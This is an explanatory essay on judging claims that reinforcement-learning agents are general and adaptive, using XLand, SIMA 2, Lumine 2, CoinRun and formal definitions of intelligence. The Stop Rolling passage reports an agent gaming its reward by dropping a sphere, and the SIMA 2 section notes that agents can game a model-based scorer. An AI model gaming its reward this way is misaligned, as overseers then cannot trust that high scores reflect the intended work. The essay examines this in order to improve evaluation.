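# How to judge claims that reinforcement-learning agents are general and adaptive

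## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called reward. It has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but for a long time each trained program was specialized. AlphaZero, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had to train separately for each game it played. Some developers now claim that a single trained program can handle a wide range of tasks it has never encountered, adapt quickly to new ones, or keep learning while in use. These claims are hard to judge because "general" and "adaptive" have no agreed definitions, and a program can score well for reasons that have little to do with generality or adaptability.

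### A robot in a corridor

A simulated robot starts on the middle square of a corridor seven squares long, with a charger at one end. At each step the robot receives an observation, which here is the kind of square it is on (plain floor, bare end or charger). It then takes an action, which is to move left, move right or stay put. Each step that finishes on the charger brings a reward of 1, and every other step brings 0. The run ends after ten steps. Researchers call such a run an episode, and the total reward in it the return. A robot that goes straight to the charger and stays there arrives on its third step and earns a return of 8. If it goes to the bare end first, it reaches the charger on the ninth step and earns 2.

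The robot is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, so the robot wanders at first. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a high return more likely. The result also depends on chance, including the starting weights and the moves the robot happens to try. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The same method with another seed gives a different agent, so a single good agent may be the result of luck.

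Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return more generally as G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, which favours quick solutions. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards, as in the corridor.

### Three places where improvement can happen

An agent usually has a memory as well as weights. The robot that turns back at the bare end needs a memory because plain floor gives the same observation whichever way the robot should be heading. In Murphy's notation, z is the memory, or internal state, and θ is the weights. z changes at every step, depending on its previous value, the last action and the newest observation. The policy uses θ to compute the next action from z, and a learning algorithm changes θ more slowly. Behaviour can therefore improve because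 either z or θ has changed, and if θ has changed, it matters whether that happened during training or afterwards.

Suppose the charger is always at the right-hand end during training. Training changes the weights until the robot always walks right and earns 8. If the weights then stay fixed and nothing useful enters memory, the robot cannot improve. If we move the charger to the left-hand end, the robot still walks to the right-hand end, stays there and earns 0.

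An agent can also improve by using its memory, while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the charger's side varies from one corridor to the next, but the robot gets several attempts at each corridor and keeps its memory between them. On the first attempt it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it earns 2, but it then has the right answer in memory and earns 8 on the second attempt. This is called in-context adaptation, because the "context" is the set of recent inputs that a network can draw on. The robot learned to use its memory this way in earlier training, where it met many corridors and could not rely on the charger being on the same side.

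Finally, the learning algorithm may keep running during use and changing the weights. A robot whose charger has moved to the left would then get no reward at first, but would improve over many episodes if it still sometimes tried other moves. It might also lose its ability to find chargers on the right. Continual learning means learning throughout an agent's use, adding new abilities while keeping useful old ones.

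All of these can produce a rising score, so an evaluator has to know which parts of the agent could change and when. Behaviour within one attempt can also mislead. For example, a robot may always set off to the left, turn round if it finds no charger at the end, and lose its memory after each attempt. In a corridor with the charger on the right, it will earn 2 on each of three attempts, because it corrects its course every time but never learns to go right first.

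### XLand and its headline claim

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, July 2021) makes one of the best-documented claims of generality. It describes agents trained at DeepMind in XLand, a simulated environment built for the work. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and co-players (the other players). The world is a walled 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players share it, and each carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

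The game gives every player a goal, which the software assembles from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold", together with their negations. "And" joins relations into an option, and "or" joins options into a goal. A player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else see an opponent. Write φᵢⱼ = 1 if the j-th relation in option i is true at a given moment and 0 if it is false. The reward at that moment is then

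r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ,

which is 1 when at least one option is true in full and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek needs only two short goals: the seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must keep the opponent from seeing it. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so the plain total of reward runs from 0 to 900. The agent receives a first-person image, a signal about whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It receives neither the reward nor the co-players' goals, and has to infer from the images whether it has succeeded.

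Stooke and colleagues estimate that about 200 relations, combined into goals of three options with three relations each, yield more than 10³⁷ distinct two-player games. Training covered a tiny part of that space. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps.

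During training, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's weights from second to second, while software selected the agent's practice tasks. The software generated candidate tasks and kept those on which random moves scored poorly and the agent did reliably better but did not yet score highly. Agents trained in populations, and when one clearly outperformed another, the software replaced the weaker agent's weights with the stronger one's. The team ran five generations of this training, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, the team rewarded agents for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, to encourage them to experiment. Without this reward and the selection of tasks, agents learned no meaningful policy.

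The headline claim is that the final agent scores reward in every evaluation task that a human can solve. The main test consisted of 11,746 tasks kept out of training, made from 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each with seven different co-players. The agent scored on about 95 per cent of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the failures and judged them impossible even for a person. Nearly all required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach. These reasons are sensible, but the team found them only after seeing the failures, and the claim would be stronger if they had defined "humanly solvable" before the test. The agent also needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to score on a task, so the claim covers how many tasks it can make some progress on but not how well it does them.

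The team also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, each meant to pose a recognisable challenge. The agent averaged a return of 585 out of 900, a strong result for first attempts. But it never scored on some of them. It could not build several ramps in a row to climb several floors, and it could not lead a co-player that was following it to a given floor. An easy version of the second task is solvable, since the same agent mastered it after further training. The headline claim thus holds for the automatically generated tasks but not for the hand-written ones. DeepMind worded the claim more carefully in its announcement, limiting it to "procedurally generated" tasks.

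The word "adaptive" needs the same care. DeepMind presented the work as a step towards "more general and adaptive behaviour" and wrote of a process in which the agent never stops learning. That process is training, during which the tasks kept changing so that progress would not stall. The evidence for quick adaptation to a new task came from finetuning, which changes the agent's weights through further training on that task. Thirty minutes of finetuning raised the agent's score by 340 per cent on average, but those 30 minutes covered 100 million steps, or about five months of uninterrupted play at the game's normal speed.

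Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in an extended version of XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reported that AdA adapts to new 3D problems as quickly as humans do. AdA adapts through its memory, which carries over from one attempt at a task to the next, while its weights stay fixed.

Developers still make such claims. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announced an agent for 3D video games, built on the company's Gemini model, and called it a milestone towards "general and helpful AI agents". In December 2026, Zou's *Lumine 2* (2026) introduced an "open generalist agent" that finishes the main stories of full-length commercial games, including an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* that the agent was not trained on.

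### Why a high return does not settle the matter

A high return may come from tasks that resemble the training tasks. The robot that always walks right earns full marks in every corridor with the charger on the right, so testing it only in such corridors will never expose the flaw. XLand's designers guarded against this far better than most by keeping the test games and worlds out of training. Even so, similar procedures generated the training and test tasks from the same stock of objects, relations and controls. One hand-authored task revealed a weakness that thousands of good scores on generated tasks had not. The goal object is beyond a chasm, and the agent has to build a ramp across, but it falls in and cannot get out. The training worlds contained no inescapable pits, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents behave as though they cannot get trapped.

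The agent may also earn its return by a strategy that nobody intended. In a hand-authored task called Stop Rolling, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent should keep it from rolling to the bottom. The reward is 1 whenever the sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The best agent of the fourth generation repeatedly lifted the sphere and let go, collecting reward while it was in the air. Its successor in the fifth generation threw the sphere back up the slope and blocked its path, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode. Both agents earned reward, but only the second did so in the intended way, and an evaluator has to look at their behaviour as well as their return to see this difference.

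An agent may also have had the ability before the test began. The developers of SIMA 2 left Minecraft out of its gameplay training and then tested it on 50 Minecraft tasks. But Gemini, the model inside the agent, had already learned from internet data, which contains plenty of Minecraft material. The SIMA Team (2025), in the technical paper *SIMA 2*, acknowledges this and treats the test as a measure of how far the agent can use Gemini's prior understanding of the game. That is worth measuring, but a good score is no evidence that the agent learned anything about Minecraft while playing. Similarly, a return of 8 on a robot's first attempt may reflect a lucky guess or a habit from training. To show adaptation, the developers would have to compare early attempts with later ones and establish that the experience in between caused the improvement.

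## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

No result could refute the bare statement that an agent is "generally capable". If the agent fails a task, its developer can reply that general capability never included that task, or that the agent needed more practice. The claim becomes testable once its author fills in six blanks:

> After [this much experience], the agent reaches [this level of success] on [these tasks], compared with [this reference]. The tasks differ from the training tasks in [these ways], and the agent improves through [this mechanism].

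Suppose the robot trained in corridors seven squares long, with the charger on either side. Its developer might claim that in corridors nine squares long, after ten steps of experience in each, the robot averages at least 6.5 out of a possible 7 on its second attempt. It improves through its memory while its weights stay fixed, and it averages only 3.5 if we wipe its memory after the first attempt. A second-attempt average of 5 over a few hundred corridors would refute the claim.

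The claim needs to state separately how much experience the agent had in training and how much practice it had on the new task. Mastering a game in ten minutes after long training on similar games is a different achievement from doing so with no prior training. The claim also needs to specify how the agent improves, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, note that many researchers use "lifelong" and "continual" interchangeably. Yet most work labelled "lifelong" emphasises rapid adaptation to new tasks, while work labelled "continual" prioritises not forgetting old ones, and an agent can do well at either and badly at the other.

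### The XLand claim rewritten

For DeepMind's XLand agent of 2021, "generally capable" becomes something like this:

> After 200 billion steps of training, and with its weights fixed, the agent earns reward on at least one of the 900 steps of its first attempt at every test task where a person could earn reward. Software generated the test tasks from the same set of objects, relations and controls as the training tasks, but their worlds and games were kept out of training.

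A single task on which a person scores and the agent does not would refute this claim. The claim therefore depends on whether a person can score on any of the roughly 600 test tasks that the agent failed. A stricter test would have people play a sample of the tasks before anyone knew how the agent had done.

Whether the claim is true, and what evidence could test it, depends on how the blanks are filled. If the tasks are the hand-written ones, the claim is false. If the required level is half of what a skilled player earns, counting the tasks on which the agent earns any reward cannot show whether the claim is true. If the claim is about adapting through further training, the experience is 100 million steps per task and the agent adapts by changing its weights.

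Several researchers have tried to fill the blanks once and for all, with a formal definition of intelligence or of continual learning. Two imaginary agents help to show what such definitions capture. The first, which we can call the table, is a fixed policy in the form of an enormous list with the right action for every situation in every task. It succeeds at once and never changes. The other, the beginner, starts with no skill and moves at random, but masters any task after a few attempts. (Assume that every task shows an agent enough to act correctly from the start. Where nothing reveals the charger's side, even a perfect table can only guess.)

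### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

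The weights favour breadth over specialised skill. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which rewards follow which actions, takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

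The table gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter considered a similar case, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored answers. They reply that they do not care how an agent succeeds, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. The beginner loses only the reward it misses while learning. If it earns 2 on its first attempt at a corridor and 8 on each of the next nine, it collects 74 where the table collects 80. The size of this loss depends on the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the available reward halves at every step, so an agent that needs ten steps to learn misses 99.9 per cent of the total.

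The formula therefore measures how fast an agent learns, but not what it knew beforehand. No one can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large random sample of simulated environments, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions.

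The weights are open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters in practice because a developer who cares about warehouses has little reason to give the most weight to the environments with the shortest programs.

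### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, regards skill as the product of intelligence and not as intelligence itself. What counts is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. For a chosen set of tasks, the formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

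θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only those curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns unreliably scores less.

Chollet measures the fraction's three terms as shares of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share that the system starts with. E, for experience, is the share that it receives as relevant new information during practice. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that cannot be derived from the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice.

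Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. System A starts with 10 of those bits, gets 50 from practice and supplies the other 40 by generalising. If we ignore ω and θ, its score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. System B starts with 60 bits, gets 20 from practice and supplies the other 20 by generalising, so its score is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. Both end up equally skilled, but A scores higher because it reached that skill with less information.

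On this measure the table scores zero, because it starts with the whole solution, so P is 1 and GD is 0. The beginner does very well. If it starts with nothing, gets 20 bits from practice and covers another 80 by generalizing, it scores 4. This ranking is almost the reverse of Legg and Hutter's, and it suits a claim of adaptation better. But for someone who only wants the work done, zero is a strange score for an agent that solves everything.

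To apply the definition to XLand, we first have to decide what the learner is. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, and gives the example of a training algorithm that produces a game-playing network. If the learner is DeepMind's whole training process, the 200 billion steps are part of its practice. If the learner is the finished agent facing a new game, everything it learned in those steps is part of its priors. A developer who counts only the minutes of practice on the new game and doesn't mention the priors makes the agent look far more efficient than it is.

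Chollet's quantities rest on the same kind of shortest-program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute them exactly either. His formula also leaves out computing time and energy, though Chollet says that one could add them. The omission matters, because systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's ARC puzzles. The puzzles, which now include the interactive ARC-AGI-3, are an attempt to make the definition practical. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence.

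### Learning that never stops

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) primarily define a kind of problem, one in which the best agents never stop learning. To make "stop learning" precise, they choose a set of policies, called the basis, and treat an agent as switching among them. The basis might contain every possible setting of the weights in a given network, in which case a learning algorithm does the switching.

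Write h for everything that has happened so far and λ(h) for the probabilities with which the agent then chooses its actions. The agent has stopped learning if, from some h onwards, it behaves exactly like a single member b of the basis:

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

A continual learning agent never reaches such a point. A problem is continual if every agent that achieves the best possible performance on it is a continual learning agent.

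Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a world that has ten hidden tasks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching between them at each step. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising because no fixed policy in the set they considered suits all ten tasks.

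The table is not a continual learner, and a problem is not continual if the table is the best agent for it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the real example of a checkers program that provably plays perfectly and has nothing left to learn. The beginner qualifies only if it keeps changing, not if it masters one task and then stops. The definition of a continual learning agent doesn't require it to learn well or fast, or to remember anything. An agent that alternated forever between two useless policies, one on even steps and one on odd, would meet the definition.

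An evaluator also could not confirm "never" by watching an agent for any finite time. Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent eventually stops. A testable claim has to name a period, and should say what the agent must achieve and retain during it. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a claim by listing ten desirable properties and requiring that the agent learn without resets and within stated limits on memory and computation.

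The choice of basis can change the answer too. Suppose the charger moves from time to time, and the robot uses its memory to find the new side while its weights stay fixed. If the basis consists of "always go right" and "always go left", the robot keeps switching between them and is a continual learner. If the basis instead consists of the robot's network, including its memory, under every possible setting of the weights, the robot stays with one member forever and is not a continual learner, even though its behaviour is the same. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that practical limits, such as the size of network we can build, usually suggest a sensible basis. But we cannot use the definition to decide whether an agent needs to change its weights, because the choice of basis determines whether a change in memory counts as learning.

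### Must the weights change?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, holds that agents must keep learning as they run. In July 2026, he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build such agents (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed accepts that information in a model's context changes its behaviour, but says the model is then only using what it learned in training. To illustrate what is missing, he describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but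 over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet.

The opposing view is that an agent with broad enough training and a long enough context will not need to update its weights. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as the leading laboratories' bet. They train models on millions of tasks in thousands of environments, hoping the models become good at learning within a single session. The argument is that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model would become useful with six months of experience in its context. On a small scale, DeepMind's 2023 agent AdA learned new tasks with fixed weights.

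Patel finds this unconvincing because a context that grows with everything the agent meets becomes too large to maintain, whereas human learning compresses experience, which itself helps people generalise. Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. That is a reason to doubt current methods, but training on longer contexts might remove it.

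The experiments described so far do not decide the matter, because they compare agents that keep learning with agents that do not. In the switching world of Abel and colleagues, the version of Q-learning that stopped learning had no memory of recent rewards, so it could not detect a change of task. A network with fixed weights and a memory might have learned in training to recognise each of the ten tasks. Behdin and colleagues report a similar contrast with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. As friction builds up, a fixed policy fails while a continual learner keeps working. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a limited context could support the learning a deployed agent needs.

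To test Javed's example directly, researchers would train a simulated robot to walk, make two copies, and cut off the joint sensors of both while leaving their cameras on. The training must not have included any similar failure. One copy would keep its weights fixed and have a context long enough to hold everything that happens after the sensors are cut off. The other would update its weights and have only a short context. Both would get the same amount of experience and computation.

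If the copy with fixed weights learns to walk again as well and as quickly as the other copy, long context was enough for this change. If it stops improving while the other copy continues to improve, and a longer context does not help, the result supports Sutton and Javed's view. If they are right, the gap should also widen as the changes get further from anything in training. If the gap shrinks whenever the context grows, the fixed copy probably just needed a longer context.

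A loss for the copy that updates its weights would count mainly against its learning algorithm, since a poor algorithm could cause the loss. Javed concedes that the simplest method, updating the whole network after each new example, badly damages what the network already knows, and Oak Lab's proposed remedy is still a research goal. A win for the copy with fixed weights would count directly against the claim that weights must change, at least for changes of that kind and over that length of time.

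## Choosing tasks the agent has not met

A testable claim has to state how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. For a long time, reinforcement-learning researchers usually trained an agent in one environment and reported its return in that same environment. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains why this is misleading. One of its examples is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a designer can write it into the program. That program will outperform every program that has to learn the policy, even though it learns nothing itself.

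Designers can tailor a learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it performs poorly in other environments for which they intended it. Whiteson and colleagues call this environment overfitting. In other areas of machine learning, researchers test a model on fresh examples to find out whether it has memorised its training examples. Fresh data from the same simulator doesn't reveal environment overfitting, because the designers have had unlimited use of that simulator and may have adjusted their algorithm until the score rose, even if they had no intention to mislead.

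Whether specialisation is a fault depends on the agent's target distribution, meaning the environments where it is supposed to work and how often each comes up. A company that needs a robot for one warehouse has no reason to care how it would perform in others. Tailoring an agent to its target distribution is good design, but tailoring it to the test at the expense of the target is overfitting.

Whiteson and colleagues propose drawing the test environments at random from a distribution G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of each. In one competition, agents had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in a wind that changed from trial to trial. The designers could not know in advance which wind their agent would face, so the agent had to adjust in flight.

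In the open version of this method, designers know G and can practise on unlimited samples from it. If G is a poor copy of the target, their agent may still cope with the competition's winds but crash in real weather. In the secret version, a neutral third party hides G and gives the designers only a few sample environments. This protects better, but it suits one-off competitions more than comparisons over many years, because someone must keep G hidden throughout. Whiteson and colleagues also describe a version that draws G itself at random. The agent might face one series of trials with steady winds and another with gusts, and could learn during each series what kind of weather to expect.

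### CoinRun and the generalisation gap

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes a direct measurement of overfitting, made in 2018 with CoinRun, a simple platform game with software-generated levels. In each level, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far end, the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the agent and ends the episode.

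OpenAI trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, so they saw each level thousands or even millions of times. The ninth saw about two million levels, each only once. OpenAI then tested all nine on new levels, averaging the results over 10,000 episodes. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's success rate on training levels and its success rate on new ones. For example, an agent that reached the coin on 95 per cent of its training levels and 70 per cent of new ones would have a gap of 25 percentage points.

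The gap was substantial for agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some of it remained even at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on the test. These thresholds do not carry over to other games or agents. A different network design generalised much better from every training set, while in a maze game a sizeable gap remained after training on 20,000 mazes. A developer who reports only that an agent trained on "thousands of levels" has therefore not shown that it generalises. The developer should report the number of training levels and the success rate on both those levels and new ones.

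The new levels in CoinRun come from the same generator as the old ones. They contain the same kinds of obstacles, and the coin is always at the end, so we cannot tell from good scores whether the agent is looking for the coin or for the end of the level.

### Four grades of novelty

"Unseen" can mean many things, and it helps to sort test tasks by what has changed since training:

| What is new | Example with the corridor robot |
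|---|---|
| Layout | The corridor is nine squares long instead of seven |
| Goal | The robot receives its goal as an input and now has to wait at the bare end |
| Rules or physics | The floor is icy, so every move carries the robot two squares |
| Kind of world | The robot has to find a charger in a furnished house, using a camera |

CoinRun tests only the first grade. The grade of a test limits what a developer can conclude from it. For example, success in longer corridors is no evidence that an agent can handle icy floors. The grades do not measure difficulty, since a new layout can be harder than a mild change of physics. Developers should also report results separately for each grade, because software can produce thousands of new layouts, and in a single average these will outweigh the few tasks with new rules.

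From the third grade on, an evaluator must make sure the test is fair. A robot cannot detect that the floor is icy until it has moved. If a task gives no clue to its new rule, failure on the first step means little, and the agent needs some chance to discover the rule.

An evaluator with only the training environment can still put an agent in situations it has not met. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides an environment's possible states into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them. If a robot always starts in the middle of the corridor and walks right, the squares to the left are off-policy,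 and a corridor with a second charger is unreachable. An ordinary test from the usual start covers only on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues call good performance there mere repetition.

An evaluator can reach off-policy states by forcing the agent to take a few random actions, or by having it take over halfway through a run that a person or another agent started. Creating unreachable states requires changing the simulator. Witty and colleagues built an adjustable copy of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player avoids five enemies and earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of a grid. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates from the screen how much reward each action will eventually bring. Then they started the trained agent in its usual position with one segment already filled in. The agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten, even though it had slightly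 less work to do.

A fall in reward could also mean that the altered state is harder. To check for this, Witty and colleagues trained further agents directly on the altered conditions as a benchmark. They also did not search for changes that would trick the agent. But the agent had always started from the same position, so its training did not require it to cope with others. The experiment shows that an agent can earn a high return with a narrow skill, but it does not show that agents with more varied training are equally fragile.

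### How new were XLand's test tasks?

XLand's main test set combines new layouts with new goals. It has 11,746 tasks but only 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, so it is less varied than it looks. The seven tasks for each pairing differ only in their co-players, so an agent that fails one because it cannot reach an object will probably fail the others too.

The team also checked agents during development on a separate set of validation tasks, which excluded any worlds and games close to those in the test set. Otherwise the team could have tuned its methods on near-copies of the test tasks, which is the overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues describe.

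The 42 hand-authored tasks require more unusual behaviour, but they do not reach the third grade either, because they share the training tasks' physics and express their goals in the same relations. One objection raised in a 2021 discussion on the forum LessWrong was that XLand's physics and goal language never change, so the agent may have mastered one very rich game rather than many different ones.

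The objection does not refute the claim about XLand itself, because XLand has far too many possible games for the agent to have memorised the answers, and people too learn nearly everything they know under a single physics. But no result on these tasks shows how the agent would behave if cubes slid as if on ice, or if the freezing gadget worked for one second instead of five. DeepMind could easily have made changes like these, since it controlled the simulator. A test that added a relation such as "under" would be harder to design, because the agent would first need some way to learn what the new symbol meant.

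### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

Commercial video games allow tests that differ more from the training tasks, because different companies designed their worlds, rules and menus. DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model. The SIMA Team first trained it to imitate examples of play. Most were recordings of people, and a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue to others. In the last stage, the team used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about the game. Success in a new game therefore reflects pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning together. To credit reinforcement learning with the agent's generality, the team would have to compare versions from before and after that stage in games that neither had played.

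*SIMA 2* trained its agent in three research environments and seven commercial games. The tests in these games start from saved positions that are not in the training data, but the paper acknowledges that maps, menus and items stay the same. To test the agent in less familiar settings, the team kept some games out of training altogether and measured success in two of them, ASKA and Minecraft.

ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds up a Viking village. Its menus, graphics and mechanics were new to SIMA 2, but gathering, crafting, building and fighting were not. One of the training games, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. Minecraft looks less like the training games, though it also involves gathering and crafting. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than ten percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft.

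Each of the 50 Minecraft tasks had 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 had some success on 26 of the tasks, and SIMA 1 on two. The figure of 26 counts the kinds of task the agent can do at all, much as XLand's headline figure counts tasks with any reward, so it is not a success rate of 52 per cent. The 15 configurations test the same trained agent in different situations, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

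The SIMA Team also recruited video game players who had never played these two games, and gave them written instructions on the controls and main mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent on 25 of the ASKA tasks. *SIMA 2* suggests that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of human newcomers, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. The people also stopped being newcomers within two or three tasks, as they learned a game's mechanics and layout.

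Two further demonstrations go beyond survival games. In The Gunk, a story-driven game about clearing slime from a planet with a suction tool, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out how to use the tool from on-screen prompts, but a team member told it what to do at each stage, so the planning was partly human. In photorealistic landscapes generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model, SIMA 2 could walk to places that people named. These landscapes are the clearest case of a new kind of world, but the team gives only examples, without success rates, and most of the tasks were navigation.

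*SIMA 2* also claims that its agent is capable of "open-ended self-improvement". One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The team then trains the agent on its own scored attempts. In ASKA, the team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Over several rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 on every task and exceeded those of human players on some.

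The agent achieved this without any new human demonstrations of ASKA, which is an important step. But it improved on tasks it had practised, and the training changed its weights, so ASKA is no longer an unseen game for it. The training also aimed to raise the same score that rose. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent can learn to earn high scores in ways that a person would not accept. Ratings by people who did not know which round a video came from would be stronger evidence.

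### Lumine 2 and the unseen expansion

Lumine 2, the agent that finishes full-length commercial games, learned from more than 10,000 hours of gameplay across 134 titles. These figures don't show how much it learned from imitation and how much from reward. The developers tested it on 35 games, 14 of which were not in its training, according to Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a summary of their documentation. The agent also receives written instructions specific to each game. An evaluator would need to read the instructions for the unseen games, because they could explain only the controls or reveal much of the strategy.

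Its most striking result is that the agent completed *Phantom Liberty*, the expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*. The expansion adds a new story and a new city district, but the controls, menus, physics and most of the combat come from the original game, on which the agent trained. By the grades above, this is mainly a new layout with new goals, as XLand's test tasks were, although the task is much longer and more complicated.

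Honkai: Star Rail differs more from Genshin Impact. It has the same developer and a similar style, but its battles are turn-based. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the first version of ByteDance Seed's agent, trained on Genshin Impact, finished the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without further training. Zou claims "hours of meaningful progress" in Lumine 2's other unseen games. That standard is loose, because an hour may be enough to finish most of one game but barely enough to finish the introduction to another.

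The number of attempts matters just as much. Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, and Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares this with about 27.3 hours for an average player. But Faisal notes that the developers have published no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so readers can't tell whether the agent finished once in two attempts or once in fifty.

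More training does not necessarily improve every ability, and a single figure for progress can hide a decline in one of them. The developers measured close combat, shooting, driving, navigation and menu use in several games. HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* reports that an early stage of training improved all five, but that a later stage made the agent worse at shooting while helping with most tasks.

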